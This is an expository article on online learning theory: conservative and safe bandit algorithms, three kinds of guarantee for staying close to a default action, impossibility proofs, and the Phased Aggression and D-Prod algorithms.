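# Online Learning That Competes With the Best Action in Hindsight and Stays Close to a Safe Default

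## The problem and three meanings of "never much worse than the default"

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies algorithms that act, observe a result and act again, with no separate training period. In the simplest version, the algorithm, called the learner, chooses from the same list of actions each round and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Often one action, the default, is already in use and trusted, such as the current web page, the standard drug or the established factory setting. Another action may be better, but finding out usually means trying it. The question is whether a learner can collect nearly as much reward as if it had played the best action from the start, while never doing much worse than the default along the way.

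*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this problem with an invented company, Zonlex, which earns a small sum for every click on its landing page. Its engineers have refined the page over years, but the manager suspects that another version would earn much more. The company needs cash, so its revenue cannot fall more than 10% below the current level at any point. Standard learning algorithms experiment "wildly" at first and could break that limit in the first week.

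Internet companies usually run an A/B test that sends perhaps a tenth of the traffic to the alternatives. This caps the loss at about a tenth of revenue, even if the alternatives earn nothing. But if the two best pages perform similarly, telling them apart takes a very long time, and stopping early gives up the improvement the manager wanted.

### The repeated choice

There are $T$ rounds and $K$ actions, and action 0 is the default. In round $t$ the learner picks an action $a_t$ and receives its reward $x_t(a_t)$, a number between 0 and 1. For Zonlex, a round is a visitor, an action is a version of the page, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

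The standard yardstick is regret against the best fixed action in hindsight, meaning the single action that would have earned most if played in every round:

$$R_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t(a) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t(a_t).$$

The regret to the default is defined like the regret, but with the default in place of the best action. Suppose 1,000 visitors arrive and the learner collects 48 clicks, where the best page would have collected 60 and the default would have collected 50. The learner's regret is 12, and its regret to the default is 2.

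Some regret is unavoidable, because the learner does not know at the start which action is best. Theorists therefore ask that regret grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero (Orabona, 2019, *Online Learning*). Ordinary regret compares the learner with one action held throughout, even though a plan that switched between actions at the right moments might have earned more.

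The difficulty of the problem depends heavily on what the learner sees after each round. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) contrasts an investor with a news site. The investor puts a dollar into one stock each morning and by evening can look up how every other stock did. This is called full feedback. The news site shows a visitor one headline and learns only whether the visitor clicked on it, not whether they would have clicked on another. This is called bandit feedback, after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different, unknown rates.

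The problem also depends on how the rewards are generated. With stochastic rewards, each action has a fixed distribution and every reward is an independent draw from it, as when visitors to a site come at random from an unchanging population. Each action $a$ then has an average reward $\mu(a)$, with $\mu_0$ for the default, and authors usually compute regret from these averages, which leaves out the noise in individual rewards. Adversarial rewards can follow any sequence, including the worst one for the learner, as when an opponent at rock-paper-scissors studies your habits.

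The learner has to randomise against an adversary. Orabona gives a short argument for two actions. If the adversary can predict the learner's choice, it can assign a reward of 0 to that action and 1 to the other in every round. After $T$ rounds the learner has earned nothing, but the two actions' rewards sum to $T$, so the better action would have earned at least $T/2$. Choosing at random prevents this, provided the adversary cannot predict the random draws.

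### Why ordinary learners begin badly

With full feedback, good algorithms keep regret to about $\sqrt{T \log K}$ for any sequence of rewards. The best constant is also known. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning* (2015) cites an upper bound of $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$ and proves a lower bound that nearly matches it. For ten actions and a million rounds, the upper bound is roughly 1,070, or about 0.001 reward units per round. With bandit feedback, the rate is about $\sqrt{KT}$. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, says that the MOSS algorithm achieves this rate, which gives a regret of about 3,200 for the same number of actions and rounds, up to a constant factor. These are worst-case figures. When rewards are stochastic and one action is clearly ahead, regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$.

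The square root in both rates hides poor performance in the early rounds, and under bandit feedback there is a good reason for it. The most obvious strategy is to play whichever action has the best average so far. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) notes that for stochastic rewards this strategy has bounded regret under full feedback but regret proportional to $T$ under bandit feedback. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, action B always gives 0.5, and the learner tries each once. With probability 0.4, A's first reward is 0, so under bandit feedback the learner never plays A again and loses 0.1 per round on average from then on. With full feedback, the learner would keep seeing A's rewards while playing B, and A's average would recover.

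So a bandit learner must go back to actions that look bad, in case their early rewards were low by chance. The crudest way is to try every action a set number of times and then play only the one with the highest average reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* calls the performance of this method during its trial phase "just *terrible*". With ten pages and a million visitors, for example, the recommended trial phase shows each page to roughly 5,000 people, however poor the page. Better algorithms, such as the UCB family, adapt to the rewards they observe. UCB computes an upper confidence bound for each action, which is an upper limit on its average reward that holds with high probability, and plays the action with the highest bound. An action with few trials has a wide margin of error and therefore a high bound, so UCB also starts by sampling every action.

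The default is one of the $K$ actions, so an ordinary learner's regret to the default is never larger than its regret to the best action. A rough calculation shows that this guarantee is too weak to help Zonlex early on. Suppose there are ten pages and the default earns 0.5 per round on average. The 10% limit then permits a total shortfall of $0.05t$ after $t$ rounds. Ignoring constants, the worst-case regret bound is $\sqrt{10t}$, which exceeds the permitted shortfall until about round 4,000. If the default earns 0.05, a more realistic rate for clicks, the bound does not guarantee that the learner stays within the limit for about the first 400,000 visitors.

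### Three guarantees

The phrase "never much worse than the default" has at least three precise readings, and theorems about one often fail for another.

A constant-loss guarantee fixes a number $C$ that does not depend on the length of the run and requires

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t(0) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t(a_t) \le C.$$

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) motivates the problem with a repeated game in which both players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss. The default is the cautious equilibrium strategy, which may choose randomly among several actions. It never loses on average, but it may win nothing from a weak opponent. An ordinary online learner can win an amount proportional to $T$ from a weak opponent, but risks losing an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$ to a strong one. The goal is to get the large winnings while risking only a constant amount.

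Under a percentage guarantee the permitted loss grows with the run, and the limit applies at every moment. This is Zonlex's requirement, with $\alpha = 0.1$:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s(a_s) \ge (1-\alpha) \sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s(0) \quad \text{for every } t \le T.$$

The left side minus the right side is the learner's safety budget. Each round in which the learner plays the default adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget on average, and a bad experiment reduces it. Wu and colleagues point out that this condition also limits the regret to the default, but that the limit grows with time instead of staying at $C$.

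A per-round guarantee looks at each action separately:

$$\mu(a_t) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) use this form in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* and note that it is tighter than the percentage rule. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2019) had earlier set the floor a fixed amount below the default's reward, which is much the same requirement.

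To see how these differ, suppose the default's reward is exactly 0.5 in every round, $\alpha = 0.1$, $C = 1$, and the learner tries one action with reward 0 in round 10.

| After round | What the learner played | Learner's total | Minimum under the 10% rule | Shortfall from the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | default nine times | 4.5 | 4.05 | 0 |
| 10 | an action paying 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
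| 20 | default ten more times | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 |

The learner meets the percentage guarantee throughout, though barely in round 10, and stays well within the constant-loss limit. But in round 10 it took the worst possible action, when the per-round guarantee would have required a reward of at least 0.45. One bad round doesn't matter if the rounds are page views, but if they are patients, the tenth received a useless treatment, and the total reward is acceptable only because the other nineteen did fine.

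With the same numbers, neither of the first two guarantees implies the other. A learner that takes a worthless action in rounds 10, 20, 30 and so on, and the default otherwise, always satisfies the 10% rule, but its shortfall exceeds $C = 1$ in round 30. The constant-loss limit, in turn, permits a worthless action in round 1, when the 10% rule already requires a reward of 0.45. This second conflict disappears from round 20 on, because a shortfall of at most 1 is then within 10% of what the default has earned.

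If every action a learner takes has an average reward above $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$, summing over the rounds shows that the learner also satisfies the percentage rule on average rewards. It may still violate a constant-loss guarantee, because a learner that loses 0.05 in each of 1,000 rounds can meet the per-round standard and still finish 50 behind the default.

### Averages, probabilities and money in the bank

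Each of these conditions also has weaker and stronger versions, which differ in how they treat chance. Wu and colleagues use three versions of the percentage rule.

The weakest meaning requires the rule to hold only in expectation, averaged over all randomness. For example, a learner might flip a biased coin on the first day. With probability 0.95 it then always plays the default, and with probability 0.05 it always plays a page that earns nothing. Its expected revenue is 95% of the default's at every moment, so it satisfies a 10% rule in expectation, even though one in twenty companies that adopt it goes bankrupt.

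A high-probability version closes that loophole by requiring all the inequalities to hold together, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for a small $\delta$ chosen in advance, when the rewards summed are the average rewards of the actions actually played. Per-round risks accumulate, so a 1% risk in each of 1,000 rounds means about ten expected violations. Khezeli and Bitar therefore let the permitted risk vary by round. If the risks add up to at most $\delta$ over the whole run, the percentage rule holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

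The strictest version applies to the rewards the learner actually receives, which for a company could be its revenue. It is close to unusable when rewards are noisy. If the first visitor would have clicked on the default but does not click on the alternative, the learner has a reward of 0 when it needed 0.9, even if the alternative is the better page. Under bandit feedback, the learner also cannot check whether it has met the requirement, because it never sees what the default would have earned that round. Wu and colleagues therefore apply the rule to average rewards in the stochastic setting. In the adversarial setting, they apply it to the rewards received, which is workable because they assume the default gives the same known reward every round.

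The per-round guarantee concerns the average reward of the chosen action, not the outcome. Moradipari and colleagues write that in a clinical trial it would keep experimentation from harming any single patient, but their formula doesn't ensure this, because a treatment whose average effect is close to the standard one can still go badly for a particular person. The guarantee also has to cover the action the learner actually takes. A learner that plays the default with probability 0.9 and something worthless with probability 0.1 has an expected reward of $0.9\mu_0$ in every round, so averaging over its random choices would make it count as safe even in the rounds when it plays the worthless action.

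### Which guarantee the question asks for

Taken literally, "never much worse" means not much worse in any round, which is the per-round guarantee. This is the right guarantee when each round affects a different person, or when one disaster cannot be made good later, but it is also the hardest to meet. Khezeli and Bitar say it is clear that no learner can promise it without further assumptions. In addition to a structure that links the rewards of different actions, they assume a known lower bound on the default's reward.

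Most of the literature studies the other two guarantees. Work on constant loss goes back at least to 2005 and has mostly assumed full feedback. A recent example, *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), proves a bound on the regret to the default of order $\log^2 T$, which is nearly constant. The percentage rule became established with *Conservative Bandits* and soon spread to problems where the learner has information about each customer. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) studies such a problem, and its default is again a company's existing strategy. This focus suits Zonlex because the manager worries about total revenue, and a single visitor who sees a dreadful page means only one lost click.

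Fewer papers study the per-round version, but work on it continues. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same inequality as Moradipari and colleagues and assumes that the learner knows the default's reward in every round. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) study a related problem in which every action must satisfy a safety rule that the learner must discover as it goes. They measure regret only against the best safe action, so the learner is not penalized for passing up an unsafe action that would have earned more.

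## Why no learner can keep every single action safe without prior knowledge

A learner must choose each action before it knows the outcome, so, as Khezeli and Bitar remarked, no learner can be sure of meeting the per-round guarantee without further assumptions. Two short proofs make this precise, one for adversarial rewards with full feedback and one for stochastic rewards with bandit feedback. In both, a learner that meets the guarantee can have regret proportional to $T$.

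### Adversarial rewards

Suppose a learner with full feedback has a guarantee that its expected reward in every round is within $\varepsilon$ of the default's, whatever the rewards are. This is the lenient version of the guarantee because it averages over the learner's random choice, so the learner can still take a terrible action as long as it rarely does so.

Let $q_t$ be the probability that the learner plays something other than the default in round $t$. The learner fixes $q_t$ before it sees that round's rewards, so an adversary can give the default a reward of 1 and every other action 0 in round $t$ without changing any earlier rewards. The learner's expected reward in that round is then $1-q_t$. To keep the promise, this must be at least $1-\varepsilon$, so $q_t \le \varepsilon$. This bound holds in every round, after any sequence of earlier rewards.

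Now suppose that the default in fact always earns 0 and another action always earns 1. The promise still binds the learner, so it earns at most $\varepsilon$ per round on average, while the better action earns 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \ge T - \varepsilon T = (1-\varepsilon)\,T.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 1,000 rounds, the regret is at least 950. Even if the default earns nothing in the first 999 rounds, the learner cannot switch, because the rewards may reverse in round 1,000. If the safety guarantee is a percentage, the same argument shows that the regret is at least $(1-\alpha)T$. Bandit feedback cannot lower these bounds, since a learner with full feedback could ignore the extra information.

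### An action nobody has tried

With stochastic rewards, an action's past rewards help predict its future ones, but under bandit feedback the learner has no past rewards for an action it has never taken. Suppose the default earns 0.5 on average and there is one untried action, which earns 0.9 on average in the good world and always earns 0 in the bad world. The learner has no information about which world it is in. It must guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every action it takes meets the per-round standard. In the bad world the untried action fails that standard for any $\alpha$ below 1, so the probability that the learner ever tries it there must be at most $\delta$.

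Imagine running the learner in both worlds with the same random draws for the default's rewards and for the learner's own choices. As long as it plays the default, it sees the same rewards in both worlds and so makes the same choices. The first try therefore comes in the same round in both worlds, or never comes in either. The probability of ever trying the action is the same in both, which means it is at most $\delta$ in the good world too. There, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner plays the default throughout and loses 0.4 per round:

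$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \ge (1-\delta) \times 0.4 \times T.$$

For $T = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is $0.99 \times 400 = 396$. A learner that never tries the action has a regret of 400, so allowing a 1% risk reduces the regret by at most 4. More rounds don't help, because playing the default teaches the learner only about the default. Over a million rounds, the regret is at least 396,000. To bring the bound for 1,000 rounds down to 200, the learner would have to accept a 50% chance of taking the worthless action in the bad world.

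Both proofs concern the worst case. They show that a learner with no information about which worlds are likely cannot be safe and also do well in every world. They don't show that untried actions are usually dangerous, or that a cautious learner usually does badly. In the bad world, always playing the default has no regret. The loss also depends on how much the missed action would have earned. If the good world's action earned 0.52 instead of 0.9, the bound would fall from 396 to about 20.

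The untried-action proof also assumes that the standard applies to the action the learner actually takes. If it applies only to the expected reward over the learner's random choice, a learner with $\alpha = 0.1$ can play the untried action with probability 0.1 in every round, or about 100 times in 1,000 rounds. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, use this kind of mixing to get regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the default. They study a separate safety cost with a known limit, and the default's cost is below that limit.

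Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, object that mixing keeps the average safe while exposing many individuals to harm. If the riskier drug works better, the best permitted mixture keeps giving it to a fixed share of patients indefinitely. In one of their simulations with 50,000 rounds, two mixing methods took unsafe actions at least 8,000 times, while their own method did so about 550 times. The adversarial proof still applies to mixing, because it already averages over the learner's choice.

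### Heaven or hell

The idea behind the untried-action proof dates back to at least 2000, when Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* mentioned a "Heaven&Hell" example in which a wrong first decision loses the reward for the entire run. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an untried action "could lead to paradise or disaster", and a learner that can only learn by trying cannot predict which.

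The closest published statement for the per-round guarantee is a remark by Pacchiano and colleagues. They note that no learner can solve the high-probability version of their problem when the actions are unrelated, because the learner must take an action to estimate its cost, and taking it even once may break the rule.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a version that needs no safety rule, because a single action can lose a large amount. In each round the learner either abstains and earns 0, or acts. Acting always earns 1 in one world and loses about $LT$ in the other, where $L$ is a positive constant. Suppose a fair coin picks the world. If the learner ever acts, it has an even chance of being in the bad world, so its expected regret is at least $(LT-1)/2$. If it never acts, its expected regret is at least $T/2$. Either way, expected regret grows at least linearly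 with $T$. This argument needs losses that grow with the length of the run, so it doesn't carry over to rewards between 0 and 1, where one bad action loses at most 1. In that setting, the impossibility comes from the safety requirement.

The most general result, from Saligrama's *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026), applies to any two worlds in which the same action is valuable in one and unsafe in the other. The learner must have the evidence that justifies the action before taking it, since the action's own result comes too late. The theorem bounds the regret in terms of how much evidence a safe learner can collect beforehand. In the example above, that amount is zero, and the theorem gives the same 396.

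### Which assumption each way out drops

The proofs judge each round separately. The percentage guarantee instead applies to the running total, so the safety budget that the learner builds up by playing the default can cover an occasional worthless try. The learner can then test the action in either world, and a few tries are enough to tell 0.9 from 0. Saligrama notes that limits on cumulative violations fall outside his theorem for this reason. How much regret a limit on the total adds depends on the feedback. Wu and colleagues point out that even a constant-loss guarantee adds almost no regret when the learner sees every outcome, but that this is not true under bandit feedback.

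A related relaxation tolerates a few unsafe actions. Chen and colleagues let the learner take an action until the evidence shows it is unsafe, and prove that the expected number of unsafe choices grows only like $\log T$. They also prove that no learner that does well on all such problems can improve on that rate, so such a learner cannot avoid violations entirely.

Judging safety by its total helps less when safety is a separate quantity that an adversary also controls. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) credits Mannor and colleagues (2009) with proving that no learner can then keep both its regret and its total violation growing more slowly than $T$. *No-Regret is not enough!* (2024) proves a version of this with two problems that are identical for the first half of the run. The learner has to play that half the same way in both,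 although they require different choices. According to *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), the best methods for this case are designed to earn only a fraction of the optimal reward. Staying close to a default's reward is easier because reward measures both goals, so low regret to the best action implies low regret to the default.

The untried-action proof assumes that the default's results reveal nothing about the other action. This is reasonable for two unrelated drugs but not for two doses of the same drug. If the learner knows that a slightly higher dose must have a similar effect, it can increase the dose in small steps and check the results after each one. Khezeli and Bitar show that such a method is possible when rewards are linear in an action's features.

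Besides resembling the other actions, the safe actions have to be informative. Sridharan and Yoo's example amounts to a drug whose side effects are proportional to the dose, where the only dose known to be safe is zero. A zero dose has no side effects whatever the drug, so giving it teaches the learner nothing. More generally, they prove that if the learner knows everything about its safe actions and still cannot certify another action as safe, its regret is at least $cT$, where $c$ is the gap between the best action it can certify and the best one that is in fact safe.

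Safe actions can also give some information, but too little to show which other actions are safe. Saligrama describes a machine that earns more at higher settings. If it is worn, running it uses up a limited heat allowance in proportion to the square of the setting, but if it is healthy, it can run at full power forever. A noisy sensor gives some evidence of wear, and more at higher settings. Suppose the maximum setting is 1, the noise has standard deviation 1, and a worn machine's squared settings may add up to at most 4. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that stays within the worn machine's limit earns at most about 63, while a healthy machine could have earned 1,000.

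The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the standard measure of how well observations separate two hypotheses. A learner that stays within the worn machine's limit can collect at most 2 units of this evidence, however long it runs. It needs about $2 \ln T$, or 14 units, to exceed the limit reliably on a healthy machine while keeping the risk on a worn one to $1/T^2$. With these numbers, Saligrama's theorem implies that the learner exceeds the limit on a healthy machine with probability at most about 18%, and that its regret is at least about 770.

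The proofs assume that the safety guarantee must hold in every possible world, however unlikely. Suppose we estimate from earlier studies that the bad world has a 1 in 200 chance of being the real one. Averaged over that uncertainty, trying the action breaks the per-round standard with probability 0.005, which is within $\delta = 0.01$. The learner's safety then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

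Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, combine such prior knowledge with mixing. In their model, each action has a fixed reward drawn from a distribution the learner knows. The safe action earns 0. If one untried action has an expected reward of 2 and another of −1, the learner can play the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, for an expected reward of 0. If the learner could never play an action with a negative expected reward, it could not discover that the second action's reward is higher than expected. The learner can also get information by asking a mentor what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

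The untried-action proof fails under full feedback because the learner sees the results of actions it doesn't take, so it can tell the two worlds apart after the first few rounds. Similarly, an investor can follow a stock for months before buying it.

### Watching before acting

With stochastic rewards between 0 and 1 and full feedback, a simple rule keeps every action safe and still has low regret. Let $c = (1-\alpha)\mu_0$ be the lowest average reward that the per-round guarantee allows, and suppose for now that the learner knows it. After $t$ rounds the learner has seen $t$ rewards from every action. Write $m_t(a)$ for the average of those from action $a$, and set the margin of error to

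$$w_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KT/\delta)}{2t}}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a sample average is far from the true mean. It implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $m_t(a)$ is within $w_t$ of $\mu(a)$ in all rounds at once. The rest of the proof assumes that these bounds hold.

The learner starts with the default and approves another action once that action's lower confidence bound reaches the threshold, $m_t(a) - w_t \ge c$. In each round it plays the action with the highest observed average among the default and the approved actions. This is safe because an approved action has a true average of at least $c$.

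For the regret, let $a^*$ be the action with the highest true average. If $a^*$ is approved or is the default, the learner's choice has an observed average at least as high as that of $a^*$. Both observed averages are within $w_t$ of the true ones, so the true average of the learner's choice is at most $2w_t$ below that of $a^*$.

If $a^*$ is not approved, then $m_t(a^*) < c + w_t$, and its true average is below $c + 2w_t$, which is at most $\mu_0 + 2w_t$. The learner's choice looks at least as good as the default, so its true average is at least $\mu_0 - 2w_t$. The loss in that round is therefore less than $4w_t$. Adding up the rounds, and allowing a loss of 1 in the first, gives

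$$R_T \le 1 + 4\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} w_t \le 1 + 4\sqrt{2T\ln(2KT/\delta)}.$$

This grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$. If the learner doesn't know $\mu_0$, it can compute the threshold from the default's upper confidence bound instead, which changes only the constant.

In the earlier example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.45. After 162 rounds the margin of error is below 0.2. In the good world, the other action's observed average is then above 0.7 and the default's is below 0.7, so the learner has permanently switched to the other action. Its regret is at most $162 \times 0.4$, or about 65, whereas a safe learner with bandit feedback has regret of at least 396. In the bad world, the learner never takes the worthless action, whose observed average stays at 0.

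The rule relies on each action's average staying the same, so it does not protect against adversarial rewards. It also requires the learner to observe the quantity that determines safety. In Sridharan and Yoo's setting, the learner sees what every action would have earned but gets safety readings only for the action it takes, which is why their impossibility result holds even with full feedback on rewards.

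Companies can sometimes use their own records as a partial substitute for full feedback. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) estimates how a new policy would perform from data collected under the existing one. This works only if the existing policy sometimes takes the actions that the new one would take. If the default is a single fixed action, as in the example, the records contain no information about the alternative.

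## When all outcomes are visible, matching the default costs little

Against adversarial rewards, a learner with low regret cannot guarantee that it does at least as well as the default in every round. With full feedback, however, it can keep its total reward over millions of rounds no more than about one unit below the default's, while keeping its regret to the best action not far above $\sqrt{T}$. The standard algorithms lack this guarantee and can fall about $\sqrt{T}$ behind the default on very simple sequences.

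### Why standard algorithms lose to the default

The best-known algorithm for full feedback is exponential weights, or Hedge. Every action starts with a weight of 1. After each round the learner multiplies each action's weight by a factor that depends on what the action just earned:

$$w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a)\,e^{\eta x_t(a)}.$$

It then picks its next action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly each reward shifts those probabilities. Below, rewards and regrets are averages over the learner's random choices.

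Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008), in *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, give an example with two actions. Action A earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while B earns 0, 1, 0, 1. Each earns $T/2$ in total, and a learner that chooses between them by flipping a fair coin every round also earns $T/2$ on average.

Exponential weights collects less reward. Before each odd round the two weights are equal, so its expected reward is 1/2. A then gives reward 1 and gains weight, so the learner favours A in the next round, when B gives the reward. Its expected reward in that round is $1/(1+e^{\eta})$, or about $1/2 - \eta/4$. It therefore loses about $\eta/4$ every two rounds, or $\eta T/8$ over the run. With three million rounds and the usual learning rate of $\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, it finishes about 510 behind both actions and the coin flip.

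A lower learning rate reduces this loss, but the learner then takes longer to find a better action. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that, with two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, this trade-off applies to every algorithm that chooses its probabilities using only the difference between the actions' total rewards so far. Exponential weights is one such algorithm. For each of them, the product of the worst-case regret to the best action and the worst-case regret to the average of the actions is at least of order $T$.

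The proof uses two reward sequences. In the first, A always earns 1 and B always earns 0. The learner starts with a probability of at most 1/2 on A. Suppose this probability first reaches 2/3 in round $\rho$. Until then the learner loses at least 1/3 per round, so its regret is at least about $\rho/3$. The probability rises by at least 1/6 over these rounds, so at least one win for A raised it by at least $1/(6\rho)$.

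In the second sequence, A wins until its lead reaches that point, and then the actions take turns winning, so the lead keeps crossing the same step. The learner has the higher probability on A exactly when B is about to win, and loses at least $1/(6\rho)$ every two rounds. At the end, B wins often enough to cancel A's lead. Because the probabilities depend only on the lead, the learner loses in these last rounds exactly what it gained at the start. Both actions finish with $T/2$, and the learner finishes with about $T/(12\rho)$ less. Learning faster helps on the first sequence but hurts on the second. Multiplying $\rho/3$ by $T/(12\rho)$ gives $T/36$, as long as $\rho$ is small compared with $T$.

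Exponential weights can reach any point on this trade-off. For any $c$ between 0 and 1/2, a learning rate of $T^{-(1/2+c)}$ keeps the regret to the average below $T^{1/2-c}$ and the regret to the best action below $T^{1/2+c}(1+\ln K)$. Constant regret to the average requires $c = 1/2$, which makes the second bound larger than $T$ and therefore vacuous.

Adding the default as an extra action with a very large starting weight does not work, and the conference version of the paper, *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average* (2007), explains why. Keeping the loss relative to the default constant would require a learning rate of about $1/T$ and a total starting share of only about $1/T$ for all the other actions. At that learning rate, an action's weight can grow by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7, over the whole run, so a better action would never get a noticeable share.

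### Phased Aggression: betting more only after winning

To do better, the learner must choose probabilities that depend on more than the current lead. One of Even-Dar and colleagues' simpler methods does this by giving all actions equal probability until the best is $KR$ ahead of the worst, where $R$ is the regret bound of an ordinary learner such as exponential weights. By then its total, which equals the average over actions, is at least $R$ ahead of the worst action's. The method switches to the ordinary learner at that point. The ordinary learner can fall behind any action by at most $R$ from there, so the total never falls below the worst action's.

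Their main algorithm, Phased Aggression, applies the same idea repeatedly and protects any default, whether a single action or a fixed mixture:

1. Follow the ordinary learner with probability $1/R$, and otherwise play the default.
2. Continue until some action has earned $2R$ more than the default since the phase began.
3. Restart the ordinary learner from scratch, double the probability of following it, and begin a new phase.
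4. Once that probability reaches 1, follow the ordinary learner for the rest of the run.

In phase $k$ the probability of following the ordinary learner is $2^{k-1}/R$. The ordinary learner can fall at most $R$ behind the default, so the phase can lose at most

$$\frac{2^{k-1}}{R} \times R = 2^{k-1}.$$

When the phase ends, the best action is $2R$ ahead of the default. The ordinary learner is within $R$ of the best action, so it is at least $R$ ahead of the default, and the phase has gained at least $2^{k-1}$. The gains from all the phases before phase $k$ add up to at least

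$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{k-2} = 2^{k-1} - 1,$$

which is one less than the most that phase $k$ can lose. The method is therefore never more than 1 behind the default.

With two actions and three million rounds, exponential weights has a regret bound of about 1,020. Rounding this up to $R = 1{,}024$ gives eleven phases:

| Phase | Probability of following the ordinary learner | Minimum lead from earlier phases | Most the phase can lose | Largest possible shortfall |
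|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/1,024 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4/1,024 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 512/1,024 | 511 | 512 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 1 |

On the alternating sequence, with the coin flip as the default, no action ever gets far ahead, so the method stays in phase 1. The loss is about 0.5 instead of 510.

Staying close to the default raises the bound on regret to the best action. Within a phase, the default is less than $2R$ behind the best action and the ordinary learner is at most $R$ behind, so each phase adds at most $2R$ to the regret. The total is at most $2R(\log_2 R + 1)$, which here is about 22,500, or 0.0075 per round. Exponential weights alone would guarantee regret of at most 1,020.

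This guarantee covers only the total, not individual rounds. If phase 1 lasts for the whole run, the method follows the ordinary learner in about 2,900 of the three million rounds, and in any of those it may take an action that earns nothing. By phase 11 it no longer reserves any probability for the default. The impossibility proof for adversarial rewards doesn't apply to this method because the proof assumes a guarantee for every round.

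The total is also measured from the start of the run. By the start of phase 11, the method is at least 1,023 ahead of the default, and it may then lose this lead plus one more unit. A manager who took over at that point and compared results only from then on could see a shortfall of 1,024.

The limit of 1 is an average over the method's random choices. An investor who can split each dollar between the default and the ordinary learner's choice receives exactly this average. A website has to show each visitor a single page, so its actual total varies around the average. In phase 1, the method randomly departs from the default about 2,900 times, and each departure can raise or lower the total by up to 1. Together, they could easily move the total by 50.

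### Building the protection into the update

Even-Dar and colleagues' second algorithm, D-Prod, needs no phases or restarts. It uses a change to an existing update rule that Tong Zhang suggested to them. The learner compares each action's reward with the default's, which is written here as $x_t(0)$:

$$w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a)\,\bigl(1 + \eta\,(x_t(a) - x_t(0))\bigr).$$

The default starts with weight $1-\eta$, and the other actions share the remaining $\eta$. The default's weight never changes because the default never differs from itself.

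This gives a short proof of the constant-loss guarantee. Let $r_t$ be the learner's expected reward minus the default's in round $t$. The sum of all the weights starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by $1 + \eta r_t$. It can never fall below the default's own weight, so

$$\ln(1-\eta) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln(1+\eta r_t) \;\le\; \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

The learner's shortfall is therefore at most $-\ln(1-\eta)/\eta$, which is about 1 when $\eta$ is small. The weights behave like the account of a gambler who keeps a fraction $1-\eta$ of the starting money in cash and bets only the rest, and so can lose at most a fraction $\eta$.

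The alternating sequence shows how D-Prod escapes the trade-off. With the coin flip as the default, each action is alternately 1/2 above and 1/2 below it. One win and one loss multiply an action's weight by

$$\left(1+\frac{\eta}{2}\right)\left(1-\frac{\eta}{2}\right) = 1 - \frac{\eta^2}{4}.$$

An action whose performance only fluctuates around the default's slowly loses weight. Under exponential weights, a win and a loss of equal size cancel exactly, so the learner can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

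D-Prod's regret to the best action is of order $\sqrt{T\ln K} + \sqrt{T/\ln K}\,\ln T$. With two actions and three million rounds, the bound that gives this rate is about 18,800, somewhat lower than Phased Aggression's 22,500.

Both algorithms' guarantees apply to a default that is fixed in advance, but a company's existing system may itself learn from data. *Exploiting easy data in online optimization* (Sani, Neu and Lazaric, 2014) extends the guarantee to any default strategy, including another learning algorithm. Its algorithm keeps one weight for the default and one for an ordinary learner, and applies D-Prod's update to the difference between their rewards. The regret to the default is at most $2\ln 2$, or about 1.4.

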